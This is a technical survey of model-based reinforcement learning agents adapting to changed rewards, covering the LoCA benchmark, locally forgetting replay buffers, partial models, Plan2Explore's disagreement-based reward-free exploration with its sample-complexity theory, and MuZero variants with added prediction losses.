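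Their main experiment used a simulated arm with two joints. Two targets are in opposite corners, and the agent receives only camera images and earns reward for every step on which the tip of the arm is over a target. PlaNet sometimes got stuck in the first phase with its usual search, so Wan and colleagues had it plan 50 actions ahead and evaluate 100,000 plans for each action, ten times the usual number.

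The LoCA experiments tested two versions of each agent. One version kept all its stored experience, while the other cleared it at the start of each phase and refilled the store with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 adapted in either version.

Maps of the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted show why. The version that kept its old experience still overestimated the reward at T1 at the end of the third phase, and it was still going to the worse target after much longer training. The version that cleared its old experience learned the correct reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. PlaNet's maps looked similar.

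Clearing the store at the right moment requires detecting that the task has changed. The agents failed even with this help, so detecting the change in reward wasn't enough. They also needed to retain what they had learned about the unchanged rewards.

### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues identify four faults that can each prevent an agent from adapting. One is updating values only for the state the agent is in. They showed this on the grid, now with a quarter of moves going in a random direction. Three agents with learned models did about equally well on task A, but only one adapted to task B. It used a one-step model and updated the values of states chosen at random from the whole grid. A second agent had the same kind of model but updated only its current state, so its values outside the zone didn't change during the second phase.

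That second agent had only partly adapted to the new reward. It mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, like the corridor agent that combined a new reward with old values. Sarsa, which has no model, ignored the new reward and did better because it kept walking to T1 and collecting 1.

MuZero has a version of this fault because its value targets use values that the search computed when the agent played. During the second phase, the stored values for states outside the zone still come from the first phase, so training keeps restoring the old values there. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's poor result. MuZero Reanalyze, the variant that reruns the search on stored play, should remove the fault, though old rewards in the stored data could still distort the search.

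An agent can also fail because its model's predictions depend on the old policy. The third agent on the grid had a two-step model and updated the values of random states, but it still failed. Its model predicted that a step towards T2 would lead straight back, because the old policy would have turned round on the second step.

The remaining two faults explain the results on the reaching task. When the agent keeps all its experience, old data interfere with new. A reward predictor trained on squared error learns the average of the labels it sees. If a share p of the stored visits to T1 date from task A, it will predict

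4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

T2 gives a reward of 2, so at equal distances the agent will prefer T1 until p falls below one third. Diluting the old data that far may take a long time.

When the agent discards its old experience, it suffers from catastrophic forgetting instead. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training it only on the zone around T1 also changes its predictions elsewhere. A smaller store of experience therefore reduces interference but increases forgetting, so changing the store's size doesn't solve both problems.

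To check this explanation, Wan and colleagues built a modified form of Dyna that avoids all four faults and uses linear functions instead of neural networks. Each of its input features is active only in a small region, so learning about T1 barely affects predictions elsewhere. It learns its model from current experience, without replaying old data, and updates the values of states it has visited before. On Mountain Car it came close to the best return in the second phase, even when half the moves were random. An otherwise similar agent with neural networks didn't adapt under any of the settings they tried. After longer training in the second phase, it forgot T2's reward altogether.

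### A replay buffer that forgets locally

A replay buffer stores past experience that an agent reuses for training. Ordinary buffers delete the oldest data first, wherever they come from. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a buffer that deletes old data only near the states the agent is visiting. Each new visit to T1 then replaces an old one, and data from elsewhere stay in the buffer.

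The agent needs a way to tell which states are near each other. It starts by acting at random and uses this experience to train a network f, which gives each state a short code. The loss is

Σ [ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + ( β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖² )² ]

Here s′ is a state one action away from s, the states s̄ are chosen at random from the others, and β is a positive constant. The first term pulls the codes of neighbouring states together, and the second pushes the codes of other states apart. The agent then freezes f. Whenever it stores a new step, it finds all stored steps whose codes are within a set distance of the new step's code. If their number has already reached the limit, it deletes the oldest.

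With this buffer, the neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and on a small grid presented as images. On Mountain Car it needed a buffer of only about 30,000 steps, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. A buffer that keeps a random sample of all past experience also failed, because it retains old rewards.

On the image grid, the agent came close to the best return for a while with the two largest ordinary buffers. By then, new visits to T1 outnumbered the old ones, and the buffers still held enough data from other places. Performance then declined as data from the zone replaced the rest.

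PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single steps would break up their data. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead kept the sequences and blanked out the outdated rewards, so that these no longer trained the reward predictor while the images and actions could still train the transition model. Both agents then came close to the best return in the second phase of the reaching task. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets change position every episode.

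| DreamerV2's buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (correct value 1) | Rest of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | About 2.5 | Retained |
| Small, ordinary | About 1 | Forgotten, including T2 |
| Local forgetting | About 1 | Retained |

If half of the training data about T1 were out of date, the formula above would give a prediction of 2.5.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that their environments are easy to explore, so random actions at the start are enough to learn which states are near each other. Reaching a target also takes only about 25 actions on average. In larger environments, a better buffer might not be enough, because distant goals are also harder to plan for.

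### Partial models

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead of pruning the data. The agent groups states by the rewards they give and keeps a separate model and store of experience for each group. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else.

The agent also trains a classifier to recognise rewards that don't fit what it has seen so far. When T1 first gives a reward of 1, the classifier flags it. The agent then finds the state's group, clears that group's data and retrains only that group's model. It can't forget T2, because no update changes the model for T2.

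Keeping three full models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. A more efficient version uses one shared model with three reward outputs and lists which stored steps belong to which group. After the reward changes, it freezes everything except the reward output for T1. It took about as much memory and time as the ordinary agent.

Both versions adapted with Dyna, and the one that needs less computation also adapted with PlaNet and Dreamer. They adapted much faster than agents with locally forgetting buffers. Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding random noise to all rewards and, in a further variant, making the zone around T1 slippery after the change. The results followed the same pattern.

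The slippery variant changes the dynamics as well as the reward, but the version that needs less computation still succeeded with its transition model frozen, probably because the new best policy avoids the slippery area. Changing the dynamics on the route to T2 would be a stricter test.

Partial models rely on rewards to divide up the environment. This suits LoCA, where only two places give any reward. The approach would be less natural for a task such as running, where the reward varies continuously with speed.

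### Newer agents and related tests

Later studies have mostly tested newer agents on related problems rather than LoCA itself. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the results of Wan and colleagues to assess whether agents can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It concludes that learning a model and searching or imagining with it doesn't by itself give an agent this ability, and it describes LoCA as a narrow test.

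The choice between keeping and discarding old data also arises with DreamerV3. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the dynamics of a simulated walker instead of its reward. The table shows the average return after the change for different amounts of training experience.

| Change | All experience | Latest 10,000 steps |
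|---|---|---|
| Actuators permanently lose half their strength | 177 | 323 |
| Actuator strength alternates | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data helps when all of it is out of date, but hurts if it later becomes valid again. In LoCA, only the old data from one place is out of date, so age alone is a poor guide to what the agent should delete.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting may make LoCA harder. *ARROW* (2026) gives DreamerV3 one buffer for recent experience and another for a random sample of its whole history. The second buffer would keep old visits to T1, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that their agent failed to adapt with this kind of random sample.

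Work on adapting to changed rewards is less advanced than work on adapting to changed dynamics. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3 to adapt a small real car to changed dynamics within about 10,000 steps, and left changes to the reward for future research. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes changed rewards. Its method adapts a world model to an unfamiliar environment after a few episodes, but only if the environment belongs to a family already used in training.

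*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) locates the problem in a different part of DreamerV3, the actor. The agent learned four small grid tasks one after another and kept all its experience. On the task it always forgot, its reward predictions still separated success from failure as well as before, but its actor no longer performed the task. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor in imagination in the usual way, which didn't reliably restore the skill in any of three runs. In one run, the score rose to 0.84 and fell back to 0.38. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined sequences restored the skill in all three.

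A designer who swaps the reward in Dreamer also retrains the actor inside a frozen world model. Nijjer's result suggests that this step can fail even when the model and reward predictor are good. The evidence is limited to small grids, and the actor started from weights that had drifted during other tasks, whereas a designer would normally start with a new actor.

### Being given the new reward

A reward swap avoids much of LoCA's difficulty because the designer knows the new reward and can supply it for every state.

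| Fault | Part affected | When the designer supplies the whole new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Values updated only where the agent is | Value function | Remains, unless the agent recomputes values everywhere |
| Predictions that depend on the old policy | Transition model | Remains |
| Interference from old data | Reward predictor | Disappears once the designer relabels the old data |
| Forgetting | Reward predictor, and the transition model if it keeps training | Avoidable by freezing the transition model and keeping the relabelled data |

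For example, the designer would change the label on every stored visit to T1 from 4 to 1 and leave all other labels unchanged. The reward predictor would then have consistent data from the whole environment. The LoCA studies didn't include this relabeling, so their negative results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 are weak evidence against reward swaps in those agents. The result for MuZero is stronger evidence, because its stored values would stay out of date even if its reward predictions were correct.

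In the successful repairs, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues removed only outdated rewards from the data for PlaNet and DreamerV2, and Alver and colleagues retrained only one reward output. The agents came close to the best return on task B in both cases, which is some evidence that what they had learned about the dynamics during task A was good enough for both tasks.

But LoCA is also easier than many reward swaps. In the first phase the agent starts from all over the environment, so its data cover the route to T2. Sekar and colleagues' cheetah, which had only run forward, had no data on running backward. T2 also gives a reward of 2 from the beginning, so representing it helps even a model trained only on reward and value make accurate predictions. The lamp in the MuZero example had no effect on the old reward, so a model could leave it out. A LoCA test in which T2 gave no reward during the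 first phase would be closer to that case.

Even with the whole new reward, success isn't certain: the DreamerV3 agents that Tamassia and colleagues tested had it and still failed to adapt.

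## Plan2Explore: exploring without a reward and receiving the task afterwards

A reward swap can fail because the agent gathered its data while pursuing the old reward. Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore agent avoids this by exploring before it has a task. It uses PlaNet's world model and trains its policies in imagination, as Dreamer does. During exploration it looks for situations where its model is uncertain, and the designer supplies a task reward only afterwards.

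### Disagreement as a reward

Plan2Explore measures uncertainty with five small neural networks that train alongside the world model. Each takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 features that the encoder will extract from the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. They come to agree where the agent has plenty of experience, and elsewhere their predictions differ. The exploration reward is the variance of these predictions:

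D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ ( μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a) )²

Here K is 5, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average of the five predictions. If the networks predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for some feature, their disagreement is 0.05. If more training data bring the predictions to 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.51, the disagreement falls to 0.00005, and the agent has little reason to return.

Rewarding disagreement instead of prediction error keeps the agent from getting stuck on random outcomes. Suppose an action sets a feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however often the agent tries the action, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep repeating it. Plan2Explore's networks all learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls towards zero and the agent explores elsewhere.

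The formula approximates expected information gain, which is how much the next observation should reveal about the environment's dynamics. With h for the features of the next image and w for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, it is

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the part that would remain if the agent knew the dynamics exactly, as with the coin toss. Each network predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed spread, so the second term is constant and the agent only has to maximise the first. That term has no simple formula for a mixture of five distributions, but it grows as their means move apart, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the means. This rewards the agent only for learning average outcomes. Once it knows that two actions have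 the same average outcome, it has no incentive to find out which is riskier.

Exploration then runs as a loop:

1. Collect a few episodes of random actions.
2. Train the world model and the five networks on all stored data.
3. Train an exploration actor and critic in imagination, with disagreement as the reward.
4. Run the exploration actor in the real environment, store what happens and return to step 2.

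The actor trains in imagination, so it can head for places the agent has never visited. Many earlier methods compute novelty only after the agent arrives, so they reward it for returning to a place that is no longer new. Sekar and colleagues tested a version of their agent that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. A simulated cheetah scored 9 at running with data from that version, compared with 784 with the full method.

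### Giving the agent its task

When exploration ends, the designer relabels the stored steps with the new reward and trains a new reward predictor, actor and critic, as in Dreamer. In the few-shot version, the designer also runs the new actor in the environment and adds its episodes to the training data.

Before the swap, the agent's goal was to find states where the five networks disagreed. The designer discards those networks, along with the exploration actor and critic that encode this goal. The goal has also shaped the stored data, but an agent that seeks what it can't yet predict should collect broader data than one that seeks speed.

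### Results on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images, using three random seeds. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million environment steps, or 3,500 episodes. A second agent with the same kind of model collected its data by acting randomly. Dreamer received the task reward throughout its 3.5 million steps, so its score shows roughly what an agent can achieve knowing the task from the start. A perfect score is 1,000.

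| Task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 17 | 829 |
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Reacher (hard) | 67 | 4 | 438 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81 per cent of Dreamer's average score, while random exploration reached 49 per cent. Sekar and colleagues describe their agent as almost matching Dreamer. This is accurate for the pendulum and roughly accurate for the cheetah, but the quadruped walked only a fifth as well as it did with Dreamer. Plan2Explore beat random exploration on 16 of the 20 tasks. Three of the four exceptions involve a robot finger, and the fourth is balancing a pole, which both agents did almost perfectly.

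The few-shot test used eight of the tasks. Plan2Explore explored for 1,000 episodes and then collected up to 150 more with the task reward. It averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1,150 episodes and 155 for an agent that had explored randomly.

The few-shot result is 92 per cent of Dreamer's and the zero-shot result is 81 per cent, but most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the same eight tasks as the few-shot result, Plan2Explore's zero-shot average was already 637, or 91 per cent of Dreamer's. The few-shot phase saved data. With 150 rewarded episodes, the agent did about as well after 1,150 episodes in total as it had after 3,500 without any reward.

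### Four tasks for one cheetah

The cheetah comparison tests a reward swap most directly, because the same body is used for several tasks. The standard task is to run forward, and Sekar and colleagues added three more: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The reward for running backward rises with speed up to 10 metres per second, and the rewards for flipping rise with rotation speed up to 5 radians per second. For each of three exploration methods, they then trained a policy for each task on the data already collected, with no new experience.

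| How the agent collected its data | Run forward | Run backward | Flip forward | Flip backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking disagreement (Plan2Explore) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Running forward for reward (Dreamer) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Acting randomly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The forward runner had learned to control the cheetah's legs well, but this didn't help it run the other way.

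All three agents used the same kind of world model with the same settings, so the difference probably comes from the data. Dreamer's training loss also included the reward for running forward, but this is unlikely to explain its failure. The random explorer failed just as badly with no task reward in its loss, so removing the reward from the loss wasn't enough. DreamerV2's ablation also suggests that reward gradients change the latent state little when the model reconstructs images. A cleaner test would be to train a model on the forward runner's data without any reward, but Sekar and colleagues didn't report one.

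Narrow data can harm both the world model and the new reward predictor, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the forward runner's poor performance. Either way, leaving the reward out of the loss does little good unless the agent also collects data that cover the new task.

### What a model for every reward costs

Broad data take longer to collect, and Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much longer in the worst case in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the problem in two phases. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives an arbitrary reward function and must compute a good policy from its stored data alone. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A policy is good if its average total reward is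 within ε of the best possible.

Their method uses artificial rewards to make the agent explore:

1. For each state and each time step, pretend that being there pays 1 and everything else pays 0, and learn policies that reach it.
2. Collect data by running policies picked at random from this collection.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting what happened.
4. When the real reward arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

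Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that it can ignore these states. If even the best policy reaches a state with a probability of one in a million, errors there hardly change the value of any policy. The model can therefore be goal-neutral without being accurate everywhere. But the guarantee only holds if the new task starts from the same initial states. If a later task began in one of the ignored states, the model might be useless.

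Jin and colleagues prove that their method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² in some environments. A single known reward requires only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward adds a factor of S to the number of episodes needed.

A simplified version of their proof shows where the factor comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, each with a probability of either 0.008 or 0.012. If the designer names the rewarded states in advance, the agent only has to estimate one number, the probability that the action leads to any of them. But if the designer chooses the reward later, the reward may be 1 in exactly the 50 states that this action reaches with probability 0.012. The action's expected reward is then 50 × 0.012 = 0.6, while an action that makes other states more likely may have an expected reward of about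 0.5. To be ready for every such reward, the agent has to learn all 100 probabilities for every state from which it acts.

Later work reduced the dependence on H, first to H⁴ in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) and then to H³ with a method by Ménard and colleagues. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that H³ is the best possible and the factor of S² is unavoidable when the transition probabilities can change during an episode.

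For an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, with ε = 0.2, the formulas give the numbers below. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, so only the ratios between the numbers are meaningful.

| What the data must support | Episodes needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | 10 million |
| Any reward, with the method of Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² | 100 billion |
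| Any reward, with the best later methods | H³S²A/ε² | 1 billion |

In this example, preparing for every reward takes as much experience as learning 100 tasks from scratch. With twice as many states, it would take as much as learning 200. On these worst-case figures, a designer who expects to use only a few rewards would do better to train the agent on each one separately.

Three later results make the comparison more favourable. In the first, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and that the total reward is at most 1. Exploration then takes about S²A/ε² episodes, and this number barely grows as episodes get longer.

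The second concerns how the designer chooses the rewards. The factor of S protects against someone inspecting the data and then picking a reward that exploits the model's errors. Designers don't usually do that. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers a limited number of rewards that are fixed independently of the data and hidden from the agent while it explores. The leading term then falls to H³SA/ε², the same as for one known reward.

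This saving appears only when the designer needs a very accurate policy. The guarantee has a second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which is more than 10¹⁷ episodes in the example. Ridel and Cohen reduce this term to H⁴S²A/ε, or 2 billion episodes, which is still far more than the leading term's 10 million. Even then, the leading term is the larger of the two only when ε is below about 1/(SH), or 0.001 here.

The third result concerns environments in which similar states behave alike. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes each state and action by d known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Its method prepares for every such reward with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, and even one known reward can require d²H²/ε². Apart from the dependence on H, preparing for every reward therefore takes no more episodes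 than learning a single one in the worst case. But the guarantee covers only rewards that are linear combinations of the chosen features. If the features leave out whether a lamp is on, it doesn't cover a reward for lighting the lamp. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to more flexible, non-linear functions.

These guarantees don't extend to Plan2Explore's neural networks. A simulated cheetah has infinitely many possible states, yet 3,500 episodes of exploration were enough for it to run well, because nearby states behave alike and the model generalises between them.

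The theory does suggest an improvement, which is to plan pessimistically once the reward arrives. Li and colleagues do this, as do Ridel and Cohen, by lowering the estimated value of actions about which the agent has little data. Sekar and colleagues trained their task policies without such a penalty, but disagreement among Plan2Explore's five networks could provide a similar one. The agent would seek disagreement while exploring and avoid it while pursuing the task, which should make its policy less likely to exploit errors in the model.

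### Choosing environments as well as actions

An agent may have to work in many versions of an environment, such as rooms of different sizes, and its designer must decide how much exploration each version gets. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, derive a rule for this from a bound on regret. Regret here is the difference in total reward between the best policy and the one that is best according to the world model. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step,

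regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E[ TV(T̂, T) ]

T̂ is the model's prediction of the next latent state, and T is the true distribution. TV is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. E is the average over the states and actions of an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. The right-hand side doesn't contain the reward, so reducing the error that this policy finds reduces the bound for every reward. Plan2Explore's exploration policy approximates this one, using disagreement as an estimate of the error.

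The bound is too loose to guarantee a real agent's performance. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100 and the error is multiplied by 39,600, so the average error would have to be below 0.00025 to guarantee a regret below 10. Rigter and colleagues also assume that the latent state preserves everything needed to predict any reward, which excludes the lamp problem. The bound is more useful for deciding where the agent should collect data next.

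Their method, WAKER, explores one version of the environment per episode. It picks the version at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise favours those with the highest estimated error, using the five-network type of estimate. They tested it with DreamerV2's world model on walking and hopping over uneven terrain and on pushing coloured blocks into place. After training, they gave the agent several tasks, with no new experience, and tested each policy in 100 random versions of the environment. The table gives the average score over the worst 10 versions, for agents that explored by disagreement or by acting randomly. The maximum score on block tasks is 1.

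| Task | Disagreement, WAKER | Disagreement, random versions | Random actions, random versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sort blocks in reverse | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Walk forward | 818 | 749 | 224 |
| Walk backward | 753 | 730 | 311 |
| Hop forward | 342 | 279 | 10 |
| Hop backward | 331 | 299 | 12 |

The pairs of opposite tasks are good evidence for reward-free exploration. Sekar and colleagues' forward runner couldn't run backward at all, whereas these agents did about equally well in both directions. In the table, the choice of actions mattered more than the choice of versions to explore. Switching from random actions to disagreement raised every score greatly, and WAKER then added a smaller improvement.

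WAKER spent more time on difficult versions, such as larger rooms with more blocks, but choosing versions by difficulty alone worked poorly. An agent that explored only the most complex version scored 0.24 at sorting blocks. With one more block than the agent had seen in training, WAKER's average score on the block tasks was 0.53, against 0.33 when the agent explored random versions.

### Which exploration reward works best

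Disagreement is one of many possible exploration rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares 24 of them in agents based on DreamerV3. During exploration, neither the exploration reward nor the task reward changes the world model's loss. Agents with the same type of world model therefore differ only in the data they collect, which wasn't fully guaranteed in the cheetah comparison.

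The rewards fall into three families. Curiosity rewards increase with prediction error or uncertainty, entropy rewards with the rarity of the states visited, and competency rewards with how clearly the results of different behaviours can be distinguished. Curiosity rewards did best overall. The table shows some of the few-shot results, averaged over a walker task and the game Craftax with three types of world model. Each gain is the improvement over learning the task from scratch, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score.

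| Exploration reward | What earns it | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Distance from similar states in memory | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Novelty within the episode multiplied by novelty over the agent's lifetime | 23.8 |
| Random network distillation | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 20.1 |
| Disagreement | Variance of five predictions, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8 |
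| Vanilla curiosity | Error in predicting the next latent state | 17.7 |
| Conditional information gain | Disagreement, adjusted for what earlier steps in the plan would already reveal | 10.7 |

Disagreement still does well six years after Plan2Explore. Conditional information gain, a more elaborate version from 2026, did worse. The top few methods perform similarly and use different settings, so their exact order may not hold elsewhere.

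Never Give Up was the best choice in Craftax, where an agent gathers materials and crafts tools. After 5 million steps of exploration and 500,000 with the task reward, it scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after 500,000 steps with the reward and needed about 3.1 million to reach 15.8. Exploring first was therefore slower for this one task, at 5.5 million steps in total. If exploration reduced the steps needed with the reward by as much on a second task in the same game, the two tasks together would take 6 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without. Exploring first would then take fewer steps overall after only two tasks, far sooner than the worst-case theory suggests.

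Training the new policy for longer in imagination didn't always help. On the walker with camera images, longer training improved both the zero-shot score and later learning. In Craftax, it improved the zero-shot score up to 50,000 updates, but it made the agent slower to learn from real experience afterwards, and considerably slower at 500,000 updates. This is probably because the model was accurate only for familiar parts of the game and the policy became too specialized to them.

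Other recent work uses similar exploration signals for different purposes. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds an exploration term to the score that a planner gives each plan. Removing it lowered success in a large visual maze by 6 or 7 percentage points, though each figure comes from a single run. Such a term would remain in the score after a reward swap, so the agent would keep exploring while it pursued any new goal. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot uses a curiosity signal from its world model to collect images that improve its vision. The paper mainly measures how well the vision model reconstructs new images, not how well the robot performs tasks.

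### Large environments and useless novelty

Exploration can't cover everything in a large environment. In Craftax, an agent has to find resources and combine them in the right order before it can see the later parts of the game. The best zero-shot agent there reached only 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task. On simpler control tasks, several exploration rewards produced zero-shot agents that matched the one trained on the task.

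The results were similar in a simulated kitchen. After exploring for a million steps, an agent that used random network distillation opened the microwave in every test. None of the 24 rewards produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet, and only the Proto-RL agent turned on the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of tests. A world model can therefore support new goals for only some of the objects in a room.

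Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, discusses a more general version of this concern, the "big world hypothesis" that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to model accurately. Jeen also discusses the opposing view that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the big world hypothesis is right, a fully goal-neutral model is impossible outside small environments, and designers have to decide which parts of the world the model should cover.

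The disagreement reward fades for pure randomness, but the agent is still rewarded for exploring anything learnable, whether or not a task could depend on it. A household robot might spend hours learning how every curtain folds when someone pulls it, because folds are hard to predict and change many image features at once. The finger tasks, where random exploration did better, may be a mild case of badly directed exploration, although Sekar and colleagues don't identify the cause.

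A designer who knows roughly what the later tasks will involve could restrict exploration to the relevant objects. This would save data, but the model would be neutral only among the goals the designer had in mind. Li and colleagues' result supports this compromise in principle, since preparing for a limited list of rewards can take much less data than preparing for all of them.

### Dangerous exploration

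An agent that seeks whatever it can't predict may cause damage. A robot's model is likely to be uncertain about what happens when the robot falls down stairs or knocks over a pan of hot oil, so the disagreement reward encourages the robot to try both. In simulation this does no lasting harm, because the environment resets after each episode. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, existing studies of reward-free exploration either measure exploration alone, test transfer after a separate training or exploration stage, or rely on mechanisms tied to episodes. An agent in continuous use would have to explore while doing its job, and some of its mistakes would be permanent.

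*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, a theoretical paper from 2022, argues that avoiding unsafe behaviour adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed. That would remove one objection to safety constraints. But someone still has to specify what counts as unsafe before exploration begins, which gives the agent some information about what people want, although much less than a full task reward would.

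Safe exploration also leaves gaps in the model. A robot that never goes near the stairs won't have reliable predictions of what happens there. If a later reward favors a route past the stairs, the planner could choose it because the model's predictions understate the danger. The designer would therefore need to keep the safety constraint in place after the reward swap.

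## MuZero with added prediction losses and exploration, tested on new tasks

MuZero's model is hard to reuse for a new task because every term in its loss derives from the reward, and the agent collects its data while pursuing that reward. Some researchers therefore train the model to predict observations or future latent states as well, and others let the agent explore before it has a task. These changes help MuZero on unfamiliar levels of the games it trained on and, in some environments, help it learn new tasks faster.

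In most of the studies below, the agent gets plenty of new experience but has to find out by acting what earns reward, so learning faster doesn't mean a reward swap has succeeded.

### EfficientZero's consistency loss

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that learns an Atari game from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that with so little data, rewards, values and search policies contain too little information to train the dynamics function g. They added a loss that compares the latent state that g predicts with the one that the representation function h computes from the next real observation. A latent state has at least a few hundred numbers, so it gives g far more to learn from at each step than a single reward does.

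The loss works as follows:

1. Encode the current observation with h, then apply g with the action the agent took. This gives the predicted state ŝ.
2. Encode the next real observation with h. This gives the target state s.
3. Pass both states through a small shared network P, and the predicted one through a further network q.
4. Adjust the networks to bring the first output closer to the second, treating the second as fixed.
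5. Apply g again and repeat, up to five steps ahead.

As a formula, the loss is

−Σₖ cos( q(P(ŝₜ₊ₖ)), P(sₜ₊ₖ) )

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Of EfficientZero's three changes to MuZero, this one made the largest difference. The scores below cover 26 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
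|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The consistency loss also addresses a problem that would make it harder to swap in a new reward. De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's predicted states drift away from its encoded ones, so a new reward predictor trained on encoded states could fail on the predicted states used in the search. Ye and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a decoder to turn their latent states back into images. The decoder could roughly reconstruct both the current image and later images from g's predicted states if the networks had been trained with the consistency loss, but only the current image if they hadn't.

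This is cleaner evidence than the decoded images from Guei and colleagues, because their decoder helped train the latent state. It suggests that even a model trained only on reward, value and policy can encode much of what is on the screen, and that its bigger weakness is predicting how the screen will change.

But the consistency loss doesn't force the model to keep every detail. In the earlier example of the robot and the lamp, suppose h drops the lamp from the latent state. Then g can match h's output perfectly without predicting the lamp, so the loss is as low as before. If the lamp were hard to predict, dropping it would even reduce the loss.

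### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested three added losses on MuZero, first using Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and then played unseen levels with the same goal. MuZero without an added loss scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest).

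| Added loss | What the model learns to do | How it could still omit the lamp | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Predict the image | By accepting an error in the lamp's pixels | 0.57 |
| Contrastive | Tell the true future frame from unrelated ones | By using other details to identify the frame | 0.63 |
| Self-predictive | Predict its own future latent state | By dropping the lamp from the encoding too | 0.64 |

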